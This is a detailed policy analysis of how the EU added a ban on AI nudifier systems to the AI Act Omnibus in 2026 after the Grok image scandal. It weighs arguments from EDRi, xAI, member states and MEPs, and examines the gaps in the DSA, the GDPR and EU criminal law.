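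The legislators have the better argument on speed. A review under Article 112, which EDRi calls the established mechanism for introducing prohibitions, cannot change Article 5 without new legislation. If the Commission had proposed a separate ban on 20 May 2026, the date of its first review, and Parliament and Council had passed it as quickly as the Omnibus, it would have become law in January 2027, more than a month after the Omnibus ban began to apply.

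EDRi has a better point about consultation. The people who raised the issue of nude images in the Commission's 2025 consultation had no draft to comment on, and recitals 10 and 11 do not explain why the legislators could not have consulted the public on the wording early in 2026.

EDRi thinks the wording may harm people it should not affect. It considers the law's concepts of intimacy and sexual content too broad, and says this could put sex workers, consenting adults, content moderators, security testers and providers of sexual-health information, among others, at risk. In its view, the law focuses on whether a viewer can identify a person and her body parts, when the wrong done to an adult is that she did not consent. EDRi accepts that the final text tries to distinguish tools made for abuse from general tools that somebody misuses, but is cautious about how well this will work.

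The text exempts images made with the depicted person's explicit consent, so it does not prohibit a performer from generating nudes of herself. EDRi's worry about over-filtering still applies, because a provider risks a fine if its system lets through too much, while the ban sets no penalty for blocking too much. A cautious company may therefore refuse all nudity, because it has no cheap way to check consent. How much this matters depends on how one weighs the lost images against the prevented abuse. Most people would probably accept a good deal of over-blocking to prevent a repeat of January 2026, but the blocking would mainly affect people who already have trouble publishing lawful sexual content.

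EDRi mainly objects to the Omnibus as a whole. The Omnibus delays the high-risk rules and moves AI in industrial machinery out of the AI Act's general regime. It also cuts the information that companies must publish when they decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk. EDRi argues that politicians should not use "a headline ban" to make such a package look protective. It also warns that a parallel proposal to amend the EU's data rules could weaken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Victims of nudifiers have a direct interest in that law, because the Amsterdam court relied on it in March when it ordered xAI to stop undressing people who live in the Netherlands.

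Spain shared some of these worries but decided differently. It opposed part of the deregulation, won some concessions and accepted the rest together with the ban. AlgorithmWatch supported the ban in April and in June signed a paper asking MEPs to reject the law that contained it. These positions are consistent, since a group can want the ban without thinking it justifies accepting the rest of the law. But a rejection in June would have left victims without the ban for the time being, and EDRi does not say how quickly it expected a replacement.

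EDRi also objects that EU companies can still develop and export systems that they may not sell at home, which the recitals on the ban don't address. This gap makes no difference to Grok, which an American company offers in Europe, but it could matter a lot for a nudifier developed in the EU and sold elsewhere. EDRi also asks why legislators acted on nudifiers while still allowing, for example, emotion recognition in policing and migration. It sees a "selective recognition of harms", in which experiences that attract political and media attention count for more. That may well be true, but it is a reason to act on the other harms too, and only a weak argument against this ban.

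### X and xAI on the responsibility of users

In early January, X held that people who ask Grok for illegal content are responsible for it. Its government-affairs account repeated Musk's warning that these users would face the same consequences as people who upload illegal content. The Hitavada's *X To remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users* reports that the account also said X removes such material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary.

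The companies later made the same argument in court. In Amsterdam, they said the user generates the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the lawsuit as one of the first of its kind. In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

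This argument has some merit. The user picks the photograph, decides what to do to the person in it and is more likely than the model to know whether she agreed. Few people would blame the maker of an ordinary image editor for a fake nude. No safeguard stops everybody. If xAI's account of the Texas case is accurate, Grok refused the man's requests and he set out to defeat its safeguards. EDRi, which has little else in common with xAI, also thinks a company should not be liable merely because somebody can get around the safeguards of a general-purpose system.

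But the comparison with uploading leaves out what X's own products did. Someone who uploads a fake nude gives X a finished picture to store and display, while users who tagged Grok in January supplied only a request. xAI's model made the picture, and Grok's account published it on X. A legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) likewise objects that X blamed its users for images the Grok account had posted.

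Section 230, a US statute, largely shields websites from liability for what other people post. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California at Irvine, says in Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) that X would be immune if a third party had created an image, but is not automatically immune when people create it with X's own AI tool.

As Bouchaud points out, X also chose to build Grok into its platform and to make the results there public by default, whereas people who use a separate chatbot can choose whether to share what it makes. xAI had more control than the word "tool" suggests, because it could change what Grok would agree to do for every user at once. In January it did so, at least for the public account. The Texas case is not typical either, since plain requests were enough at the start of the scandal.

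The Amsterdam court held that xAI controls Grok's functions and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whoever writes the requests. The judge considered it plausible that the companies were culpably contributing to a climate of online abuse, but he granted the order without deciding whether they are liable for particular images alongside the users. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, therefore slightly overstates the ruling by describing it as a rejection of the argument that liability lies with users. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, says more carefully that both companies must prevent unlawful output even though third parties write the prompts.

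The judge also noticed a contradiction in the companies' defence. They said that users could no longer generate child sexual abuse material with Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance. The second claim is much more believable, and it is more useful to xAI because it supports a duty to take reasonable precautions rather than to achieve perfect results.

xAI has pursued some of its users. In the Texas complaint, it says that it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, and that these led to close to 250 arrests in 2026, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. These are xAI's own figures, and reports to the clearing house concern children. They tell us little about what happens to a man who undresses an adult colleague.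 For her, X's promise to treat him like an uploader is only as good as its treatment of uploaders, and X had ignored or rejected the reports from Maddie, the student in Bloomberg's article.

The EU's ban is compatible with holding users responsible, because it applies both to providers and to deployers who set out to make the prohibited material. But most people who used Grok to digitally undress strangers on X were probably acting privately, so they fall under national criminal law, and the AI Act's burden falls mainly on xAI.

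### Where the sides part

Four disagreements run through these positions, and the evidence can go some way towards settling each of them:

- **Gaps in existing law.** France thought that EU law did not expressly prohibit generating this material, while Slovenia thought that existing acts already regulated the issue.
- **Causation.** Spain gave Grok as its reason, Lagodinsky said that the ban was about more than Grok, and Greens/EFA claims the initiative in Parliament. EDRi's charge of haste is stronger if the ban was a reaction to one scandal.
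- **The fit of the text.** Supporters mostly described apps built to produce nudes. Grok is a general tool, and many of its pictures showed women in bikinis.
- **Enforcement.** France expected the ban to keep harmful systems off the market. xAI's claim that no safeguard is perfect leaves regulators to decide how much prevention is enough, and to make a company outside the EU provide it.

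## Whether EU law already forbade what Grok did

EU law treated the images and the software that made them differently. In January 2026 the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called Grok's sexual output with childlike images illegal, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*. Two months later the Commission told MEPs that the AI Act did not ban systems that produce such images. Both statements can be true, because making or sharing a picture can be a crime even where selling the software is legal. Several laws applied to some part of the scandal, and each left something out:

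| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it left open in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibitions | Providers and deployers | Before release and during use | Sexual images of any kind |
| AI Act, labelling | Providers and deployers | On creation and publication | Not yet in force; permits labelled images |
| DSA, illegal content | Platforms | After sharing | Images nobody posts or reports |
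| DSA, systemic risks | Very large platforms | Before risky new functions, then yearly | Separate apps and websites |
| Data protection law | Companies, and users who publish | Before and during use | Private users; invented people |
| Directive 2011/93/EU | Anyone, through national law | On creation, possession and sharing | Adults; most swimwear images |
| Directive (EU) 2024/1385 | Anyone, through national law | On sharing | National laws not due until June 2027 |
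| National criminal law | Mainly users | Usually on sharing | Varied by country |

### The AI Act and the Commission's letter

None of the AI Act's eight original prohibitions covered sexual images. The closest were the bans on manipulating people and on exploiting vulnerable groups such as children, but both concern systems that distort somebody's behaviour, and the women whose photographs Grok altered were usually not using it.

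The duty to label deepfakes did not yet apply either; it began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Labels would have made little difference in January, since the replies came from Grok's own account and were already recognizable as artificial. Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026), in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, add that the labelling rules give victims no redress, and that the code of practice for the large models behind such tools left providers considerable discretion.

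The coalition of 57 MEPs asked the Commission whether the AI Act or any other EU legislation "clearly banned" nudifier apps from the market. The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (11 March 2026) gives the fullest account of the reply. The Commission wrote that it had examined whether the current AI Act banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit deepfake nudes, and had "concluded that they would not".

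The Commission conceded less than the headlines suggested, because the sentence they rely on is only about the AI Act. The Next Web reported that existing EU law, including the AI Act, did not ban such systems, and the Irish Times headline is equally broad. The MEPs had also asked about other EU laws, but the published quotations do not answer that part of their question. The sentence also does not cover whether people may make or share the images, or address pictures of women in bikinis, which are not nudes.

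The admission still mattered, because the AI Act was the obvious place for a rule that keeps a whole type of AI system off the market. The Commission noted that member states and MEPs were proposing a ban, but did not conclude from the admission that the EU needed one. In a written answer to four members of the European People's Party, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. By the day the ban began to apply, she was saying that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about it, was "not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

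The Commission could have identified the problem sooner. It missed the August 2025 deadline for its first yearly review of the prohibited practices, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) notes. A report that August would have come four months before the "edit image" button appeared. Legislators would have had the Commission's analysis when they started work on the Omnibus, though the report could hardly have led to a ban by Christmas.

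### The Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates what platforms must do about illegal content, but relies on other EU laws and national law to define which pictures are illegal. Platforms must let people report illegal content, and can become liable if they know about it and don't act promptly. Heinz and Batista Cabanas call the DSA reactive because a woman has to find the picture and report it first, by which time others may have copied it.

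The protection from liability covers material that users provide, so it may not apply to pictures that Grok itself made and posted.

Very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services create at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. The risks include gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being as well as illegal content, so a large number of bikini pictures counts as a risk even if each picture is legal. Platforms must also do an assessment before launching any new function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

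This last duty weakens one of the main arguments for the ban, that the DSA is enforced only after the harm. CADE Project's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy* attributes that objection to Kim van Sparrentak, who led the 57 MEPs' initiative, and reports that the MEPs also thought the DSA was not enough because it regulates platforms rather than AI systems. They were right that it regulates platforms. But X had to assess Grok's image functions before release if they were likely to have a critical impact, and it is hard to see how a public undressing tool would not. Even so, the DSA requires a platform only to consider the danger and respond reasonably, and has no rule that a chatbot may never undress a real person.

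X does not seem to have made that assessment in any of its yearly reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, read all three and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on the platform as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

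If Vergnolle is right, X was breaking EU law before the first complaints about the "edit image" button, and the Commission could have noticed, because platforms have to send it their risk assessments. Grok had been making pictures for over a year by then, so an assessment of X's risks that omitted Grok was obviously incomplete.

When the scandal broke, the Commission first ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. It had no formal investigation under way at that stage, and Virkkunen told MEPs that existing rules let regulators respond, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers further action against Grok over AI nudification concerns*. Some MEPs found this too slow. In Renew Europe's *Grok's AI porn must stop* (8 January 2026), the Slovak liberal Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová said the Commission could open proceedings immediately and suspend Grok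 while they ran. "We are not powerless", she said, "but we seem to choose to be". In *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), a briefing for that month's debate, the European Parliament also expected members to call for stronger and faster enforcement.

The Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. It is also checking whether X carried out the special assessment and sent it to the Commission before deploying Grok's functions. The Commission announced no temporary suspension, perhaps because X had restricted bikini edits twelve days earlier.

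On 3 December 2026, more than ten months later, the investigation was still open, and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings or fine over Grok. That is slow but not unusual for a DSA case. On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements in a case it had opened in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Preliminary findings are only an accusation, and the company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. If the Grok case moved at the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings in the second half of 2028.

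X's other case took about as long to produce a result. The Commission began investigating the platform in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for breaches unrelated to Grok. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to an AFP report on Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). This suggests that the DSA can change what X does, but that it takes years. Grok's output surged within days, and the only DSA power fast enough to respond was a temporary order of the kind Cifrová Ostrihoňová asked for.

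### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a photograph of a recognisable person as personal data. A company that alters one needs a lawful reason and must build data protection into its product from the start. If the processing is likely to be high-risk, the company must also assess the effects beforehand. The GDPR can therefore apply before a product is released, as the DSA's risk rules can. Unlike most criminal laws on intimate images, the GDPR does not depend on how much of the body a picture shows, so it covers an unwanted bikini picture as well as a nude.

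The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises X for the whole EU. It had been in contact with X since the first press reports and notified it of a formal inquiry on 16 February. The inquiry concerns the apparent creation and publication of harmful "intimate and/or sexualised images" of people in the EU, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The commission is checking whether X processed people's data lawfully, designed the service with data protection in mind and carried out the required impact assessment.

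GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover (European Business Magazine, *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*, 2026). That maximum applies to breaches of the basic principles, such as processing data without a lawful reason. The limit is 2% for failing to design for data protection or to carry out an impact assessment. The Data Protection Commission had announced no outcome by early December 2026.

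The GDPR also has gaps. Heinz and Batista Cabanas object that it does not prohibit deepfakes as such, and that humiliation and reputational damage call for other remedies, such as defamation and criminal law. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, so it normally does not cover a person who makes an image and keeps it private, though it does cover the company that provides the tool. It also protects only real people, so a sexual image of an invented child may contain no personal data if it is not based on anyone's photograph, even though it can still be child sexual abuse material.

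The Irish inquiry and the Commission's DSA investigation both concern Grok within X, but most of the content showing nudity and sexual acts came from Grok's separate website and app.

The Amsterdam judgment, which rested on the GDPR, is the best evidence that existing EU law could be used against the company behind Grok. The court ruled three months after the "edit image" button appeared, without needing a ban on nudifiers. But its order protected residents of only one country, and somebody had to go to court to get it.

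### Criminal law

Directive 2011/93/EU, more than a decade old at the time of the scandal, requires every member state to make it a crime to produce, possess or share child sexual abuse material. The definition includes realistic images of a child in sexually explicit conduct and, where the purpose is primarily sexual, of a child's sexual organs, so a photorealistic fake can qualify. The worst of the material from Grok's website was almost certainly illegal as soon as a user made it, even if the user never shared it.

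Many of the images on X did not meet that definition. Vergnolle treats the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 23,000 images as a count of child sexual abuse material, but it includes images of people in swimwear. A picture of a girl in a bikini is not automatically child sexual abuse material under the directive, so the number that met the definition was probably much lower.

The directive is also poorly suited to making companies liable. Member states must be able to hold a company liable if one of its leaders committed the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision let somebody under its authority do so. The second ground does not cover Grok's users, who are not under xAI's authority.

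Adults had weaker protection. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to make two kinds of publication a crime when the person shown has not consented and serious harm is likely:

- making intimate images of somebody available to the public
- producing or altering images so that somebody appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making them available to the public

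Threatening to do either in order to coerce somebody must be a crime too. The maximum sentence must be at least a year in prison. But member states have until 14 June 2027 to put this into national law, so in January 2026 the directive did not yet oblige any of them to have these offences.

Even a country that had adopted the directive's rules before the deadline might not have outlawed most of Grok's pictures. The rule on altered images covers only those that appear to show sexual activity, which a picture of a woman standing in a bikini does not. It is debatable whether a faked nude falls under the general rule on intimate images, since the body shown is not the woman's own. Creating a picture without publishing it is not an offence under the directive. Heinz and Batista Cabanas note that the directive does not target nudifier apps either.

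Until the deadline, victims had to rely on their own country's laws. France already punished the sharing of sexual deepfakes with up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Spain still had only a bill.

Ireland had a 2020 law against sharing intimate images without consent, known as Coco's Law after Nicole Fox Fenlon, a young woman who killed herself after years of online abuse. Her mother, Jackie Fox, told the European Parliament in March that the law needed amending to include AI-generated images. It already goes some way towards this, because its definition includes pictures of what "purports to be" a person's body. Her criticism is stronger when applied to people who make such images but don't share them. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by that month,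 so they evidently thought some existing offences could apply.

### The Paris investigation of X and Musk

French prosecutors are trying to use criminal law against the companies and their leaders as well as users. The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation of X in 2025 over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data extraction. On 2 January 2026, after complaints from two members of the French parliament, it added Grok's images to that investigation. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for questioning on 20 April, but Musk did not appear.

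The case passed to investigating judges in May. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). French judges take this step before any decision on a trial, when there is serious or consistent evidence against a suspect. The suspicions include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material and the creation of sexual deepfakes by Grok. Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated.

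The judges had apparently not granted the request by the end of August. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling, in a book due out on 2 September, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. No conviction or trial had followed by early December.

The Paris case is a partial answer to France's own argument that criminal law can't keep harmful systems off the market. If a court convicts a company for what its image generator made, other companies will presumably take more care before they release one. But prosecutors have to prove complicity, which normally means showing that somebody knowingly helped with the offence, and that is much harder than showing that a product lacked safeguards.

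### How much of the gap was real

Slovenia warned the Council against duplicating existing law, and Vergnolle similarly asks whether new provisions are the best approach when authorities have not vigorously enforced the old ones. Her argument is strong for Grok on X. The DSA required X to consider what Grok might do, and the GDPR required a lawful reason for altering strangers' photographs. Both could apply before release, to the company responsible, and to bikini pictures as well as nudes. By December 2026 neither EU-wide proceeding had reached a finding. The failure over Grok on X was mostly in enforcement, and the new prohibition will also depend on authorities acting promptly.

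The argument is much weaker for other nudifiers. A small website that only undresses people is not a very large platform, so the DSA does not require it to report systemic risks. If a man uses it to make a nude of an adult colleague for his private use, Directive (EU) 2024/1385 does not make that a crime, and the GDPR's exemption for personal activity probably covers him. The GDPR still binds the website's operator, but it has no express rule against offering such a tool, so a data protection authority has to build a case from general principles. Before the ban, no EU provision expressly made the product unlawful. Michael McNamara told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that there was "perceived to be a lacuna", and for these products that perception was accurate.

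MEPs could reasonably want both enforcement and a new rule. Cifrová Ostrihoňová, who had complained in January that the Commission was not using its powers, later asked Virkkunen whether existing legislation was enough and said the EU needed to go further, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*.

An explicit ban can also make the older law easier to use. The DSA relies on other laws to define illegal content, so before the ban an app store could reply that a nudifier was distasteful but lawful to sell. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people away from these apps. It could have asked them about the risk of gender-based violence long before the ban.

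## From the scandal to the 11 March agreement, and whether Grok caused it

### The first demands, January 2026

Politicians began to call for an EU ban about two weeks after X added the "edit image" button. On 8 January 2026 Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, said its members had written to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová said that nudifiers and AI-generated child pornography "should be banned in Europe. Full stop." According to La Moncloa, Spain's government proposed a ban to the other member states that month in response to Grok's images.

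The best-known demand is a letter from 57 MEPs, led by Kim van Sparrentak. MLex reported it on 15 January, the day after X announced its block on bikini edits. CADE Project lists signatories from five groups: the European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats, Renew, the Greens and The Left. The Commission later replied to several MEPs, including Barry Andrews, an Irish member of Renew. The 57 were only about 8% of Parliament's 720 members, but their groups hold roughly two thirds of the seats, so a ban had supporters in all the groups that usually form a majority.

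The MEPs wanted the Commission to ban nudifiers under the AI Act, and to say whether the Act already banned them. They also warned that enforcement against large platforms alone would leave similar apps running elsewhere (Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps*). The letter could not change Article 5 by itself, and the Commission took about eight weeks to answer. Four days after MLex's report, 54 MEPs from the same five groups sent von der Leyen a separate letter asking her to act on the dangers of X as a social network (Agence Europe's *54 MEPs call for European social media as an alternative to X*).

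The Omnibus was at a convenient stage for additions. The Commission had sent it to Parliament in November, but Parliament announced it in plenary only on 19 January and appointed Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as rapporteurs on 21 January, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. Cyprus circulated its first compromise text among the governments two days later, according to a chronology on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. Parliament and the governments therefore started detailed work in the same week, while Grok was still in the news.

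The Commission was also examining a ban, at least in private, according to a Politico report cited by Werner (2026) in *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*. Yet the rapporteurs left a ban out of their draft report of 9 February, which Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* described as making only minor changes to the Commission's proposal. According to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*, other groups then considered amendments and discussed how to word a ban that would fit the rest of the AI Act.

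### How the ban got into the Council's position

Spain's proposed ban also failed at first. Cyprus left it out of the second compromise text, which governments discussed on 18 February and could comment on in writing until 26 February. In its comments, Spain proposed the ban again and called it a red line. France supplied its own wording, with separate bans for sexual content made without consent and for child sexual abuse material, as the Council of the EU's compilation of the comments shows.

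Cyprus gave way on 10 March and included the ban in the final draft of the Council's position. Bertuzzi reported that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole file. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI that generates sexual* confirms that the four countries supported the addition but does not mention a threat, so the evidence for the threat comes mainly from Bertuzzi's sources.

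The four could have carried it out. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Spain have about 45% between them, so they needed only a fourth government, and Slovakia was enough even with little more than 1% of the population.

It is unclear whether they would have gone through with it. Without an Omnibus, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August with the technical standards still missing, and Germany in particular wanted relief for its industry. But Cyprus had little reason to test their resolve, because accepting the ban was much better than risking the timetable. Finland disliked the delay that a new prohibition might cause and Slovenia worried about duplication, but probably few governments wanted to be seen defending nudifiers.

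The member states' ambassadors endorsed the Council's position on 13 March. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that they added a last-minute exception that would let the police generate synthetic child abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks. The rest of the position largely followed the Commission's proposal, but the governments replaced its flexible timetable for the high-risk rules with fixed dates. They also restored the duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from those rules, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026).

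### What the political groups agreed on 11 March

On 11 March, Parliament's two rapporteurs met the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate on a proposal for the other groups. According to Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*, the compromise amendments of that date contained a ban on nudifiers that exempted systems with effective safety measures. They also set the same fixed dates for the high-risk rules as the Council's text, in December 2027 and August 2028, and would have given the safety laws for particular products precedence over the AI Act.

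Centre-right and centre-left members brokered the deal, according to The Next Web, and their gains differed.

The EPP's main gain was relief for industry. According to Greens/EFA, the group's German Christian Democrats had pushed to take medical devices, toys, smartwatches and smart glasses out of the AI Act's general regime. The agreement gave them much of what they wanted. Kokalari's statement after the committee vote was about deadlines, overlapping laws and competitiveness, and did not mention the ban.

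McNamara, who spoke for Renew on the compromise, welcomed the ban as something citizens expected. Renew had asked for a ban in January, so it got both the delays and the ban.

The Greens got the ban, which they say began as their amendment, but not the wider package they wanted. Van Sparrentak complained that they "had to push hard against Conservatives" for something that should have been obvious. She objected even more to the changes for products, saying, "Instead of one standard for high risk AI, EPP now wants twelve."

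Her complaint about conservatives is hard to check. Some EPP members had signed her letter, and Kokalari co-led the talks that produced the ban. Any resistance probably came from reluctance to add new obligations to a simplification law, since hardly anyone defended the apps.

Industry did not get everything it wanted either. The agreement cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three and restored the registration duty, as the Council's text did.

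In Parliament, the ban on nudifiers was at most partly a trade for delaying the high-risk rules. The delay had broad support before anybody added the ban, because companies could not easily comply with rules whose standards did not exist, and the Council had settled on the same dates. The ban made the package easier to accept for members who disliked the rest of it. The clearer trade was between the ban and the exemptions for products, which mattered most to the EPP and which the Greens opposed.

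The delay still leaves other people worse off. Someone whom recruitment software wrongly rejects in the autumn of 2026 will not have the protections that the original AI Act promised from that August, because they now start in December 2027. A woman whose colleague wants to make a fake nude from her photograph gets a new protection a year earlier, in December 2026. The nudifier ban did not require the delay, and the two measures were in one law because that was the law being negotiated at the time.

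The agreement was not yet final, even within Parliament. McNamara told Duball and White that some technical negotiations were continuing, and a last technical meeting was due on 13 March. At least one provision seems to have changed. Under the 11 March amendments, companies could have used sensitive personal data to detect bias in systems that are not high-risk without having to show that this was strictly necessary. A week later the committees restored that requirement, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

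### Why reports confuse March and May

Many reports treat the 11 March agreement as if it had settled the law. The Next Web wrote that the AI Act "will now contain an explicit ban", although the same article explains further down that committee and Council stages were still to come. The DPO Centre's *EU AI Act amendments political agreement* (2026) credits the agreement to the European Council, which is the summit of national leaders and does not pass laws. Four separate decisions get mixed up:

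| Date in 2026 | Who decided | What they settled |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Negotiators for Parliament's political groups | A draft of Parliament's position |
| 13 March | Member states' ambassadors | The Council's position |
| 26 March | Parliament's plenary | Parliament's position |
| 7 May | Parliament and the Council | The content of the law, subject to final votes |

The Commission's admission about the AI Act is unlikely to have supplied the political impetus for the amendment, although The Next Web also states that it did. The admission became public on 11 March, a day after the ban appeared in the Council's draft, and in the passage that The Irish Times quotes, the Commission was already referring to proposals from member states and MEPs. The admission may have helped the ban's supporters defend it afterwards.

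### From Parliament's position to law

The two committees adopted the position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Both institutions' positions now included the ban, so their negotiators had to agree only on its wording and start date.

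Most of the conflict in the trilogues was about industry. The Greens said in The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* that the last round slipped by a week because the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, tried to exempt German industry. Parliament and the Council reached their deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Kokalari said Parliament had wanted to move twelve product laws out of the AI Act's general regime, but the Council had agreed to move only the one on machinery, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The ban survived, but the EPP lost much of what it had gained in March.

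Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). Support had fallen from 89% of those voting in March to 65%. The totals do not show why, but the ban is an unlikely reason because the March text also included it. The machinery deal and the smaller relief for other products are more likely reasons.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

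Several parties have claimed credit for the ban. La Moncloa describes it as Spain's proposal, the Greens as their initiative, and McNamara said in June that he was proud "this Parliament fought for the ban". All three can be partly right. Spain had pressed for a ban in the Council since January, and members of several groups had done the same in Parliament. But by the time the two institutions negotiated, neither had to persuade the other to accept one.

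### Evidence that Grok was the trigger

The sponsors said Grok was their reason. Spain named it in its written comments to the Council and again when the deal was reached, and the 57 MEPs wrote while the images were still spreading. This is decent evidence that Grok was the cause, but not the best available, because politicians often use current news to justify something they already wanted. Sergey Lagodinsky's remark that the effort was not only about Grok is another reason for caution.

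A better test is to compare the member states' positions before and after the scandal. In May 2025, most of them told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. Ten months later, four member states reportedly threatened to block a law that most of the others wanted unless it included a new prohibition. Nudifiers had existed throughout, and ten more months of experience with the old prohibitions can hardly explain the change, since none of those prohibitions concerned sexual images.

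The Commission's conduct fits this. When it drafted the Omnibus in autumn 2025, it already had evidence about nudifiers from its consultation that year, but it left nudifiers out of the draft. This does not prove indifference, since the Omnibus was supposed to reduce obligations and a new ban would have looked out of place. But without outside pressure, the Commission evidently did not consider nudifiers urgent enough to make an exception.

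In January, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act as an adviser to one of its rapporteurs, told IAPP why the 2024 law didn't ban nudifier apps. She said bans were "almost toxic" during those negotiations, especially to the member states, and it would have taken "a massive cross-country scandal" for them to consider going so far. Her comment was about the earlier negotiations, but the Grok affair was very much the kind of scandal she described, and within two months the Council backed a ban.

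The early drafts of 2026 may be the strongest evidence that Grok caused the ban. Spain asked for the ban in January, at the height of the scandal, but the Cyprus presidency left it out of its second text and the rapporteurs left it out of theirs. If the ban came close to missing the Omnibus even after Grok had posted well over a million sexualised images, it would have had very little chance without the scandal.

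### What Grok does not explain

Schools and the police had dealt with nudifier cases for years before Grok made the problem larger and more visible. By Genevieve Oh's count, Grok's public account produced far more of these images than the specialised websites did, and it posted them where journalists and MEPs could see them. When a man used a paid website to undress a classmate, there was much less for anyone to see and react to.

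People had asked for bans before the scandal, and not only in the Commission's 2025 consultation. In Britain, Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called for a ban on these apps in April 2025, and the government promised one that December, days before the "edit image" button appeared. This is the best reason to doubt that only Grok could have produced a ban, since a European government had already decided on one for other reasons.

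But the British promise was narrower than what the EU adopted. A 3 February contribution in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) criticises existing commitments for covering only products made specifically for nudification. They would not have covered a general chatbot such as Grok.

The Commission's review of the prohibited practices was also overdue. In March 2026 The Next Web expected it in April, but the Commission produced it on 20 May, more than nine months late and after the ban had been agreed. If the Commission had reported the potential gap on time, supporters of a ban could have cited an official document when the Omnibus came out in November. That might have been enough for an amendment. It might equally have gone unnoticed among the other complaints about the AI Act, since most governments had just told the Commission not to change the list.

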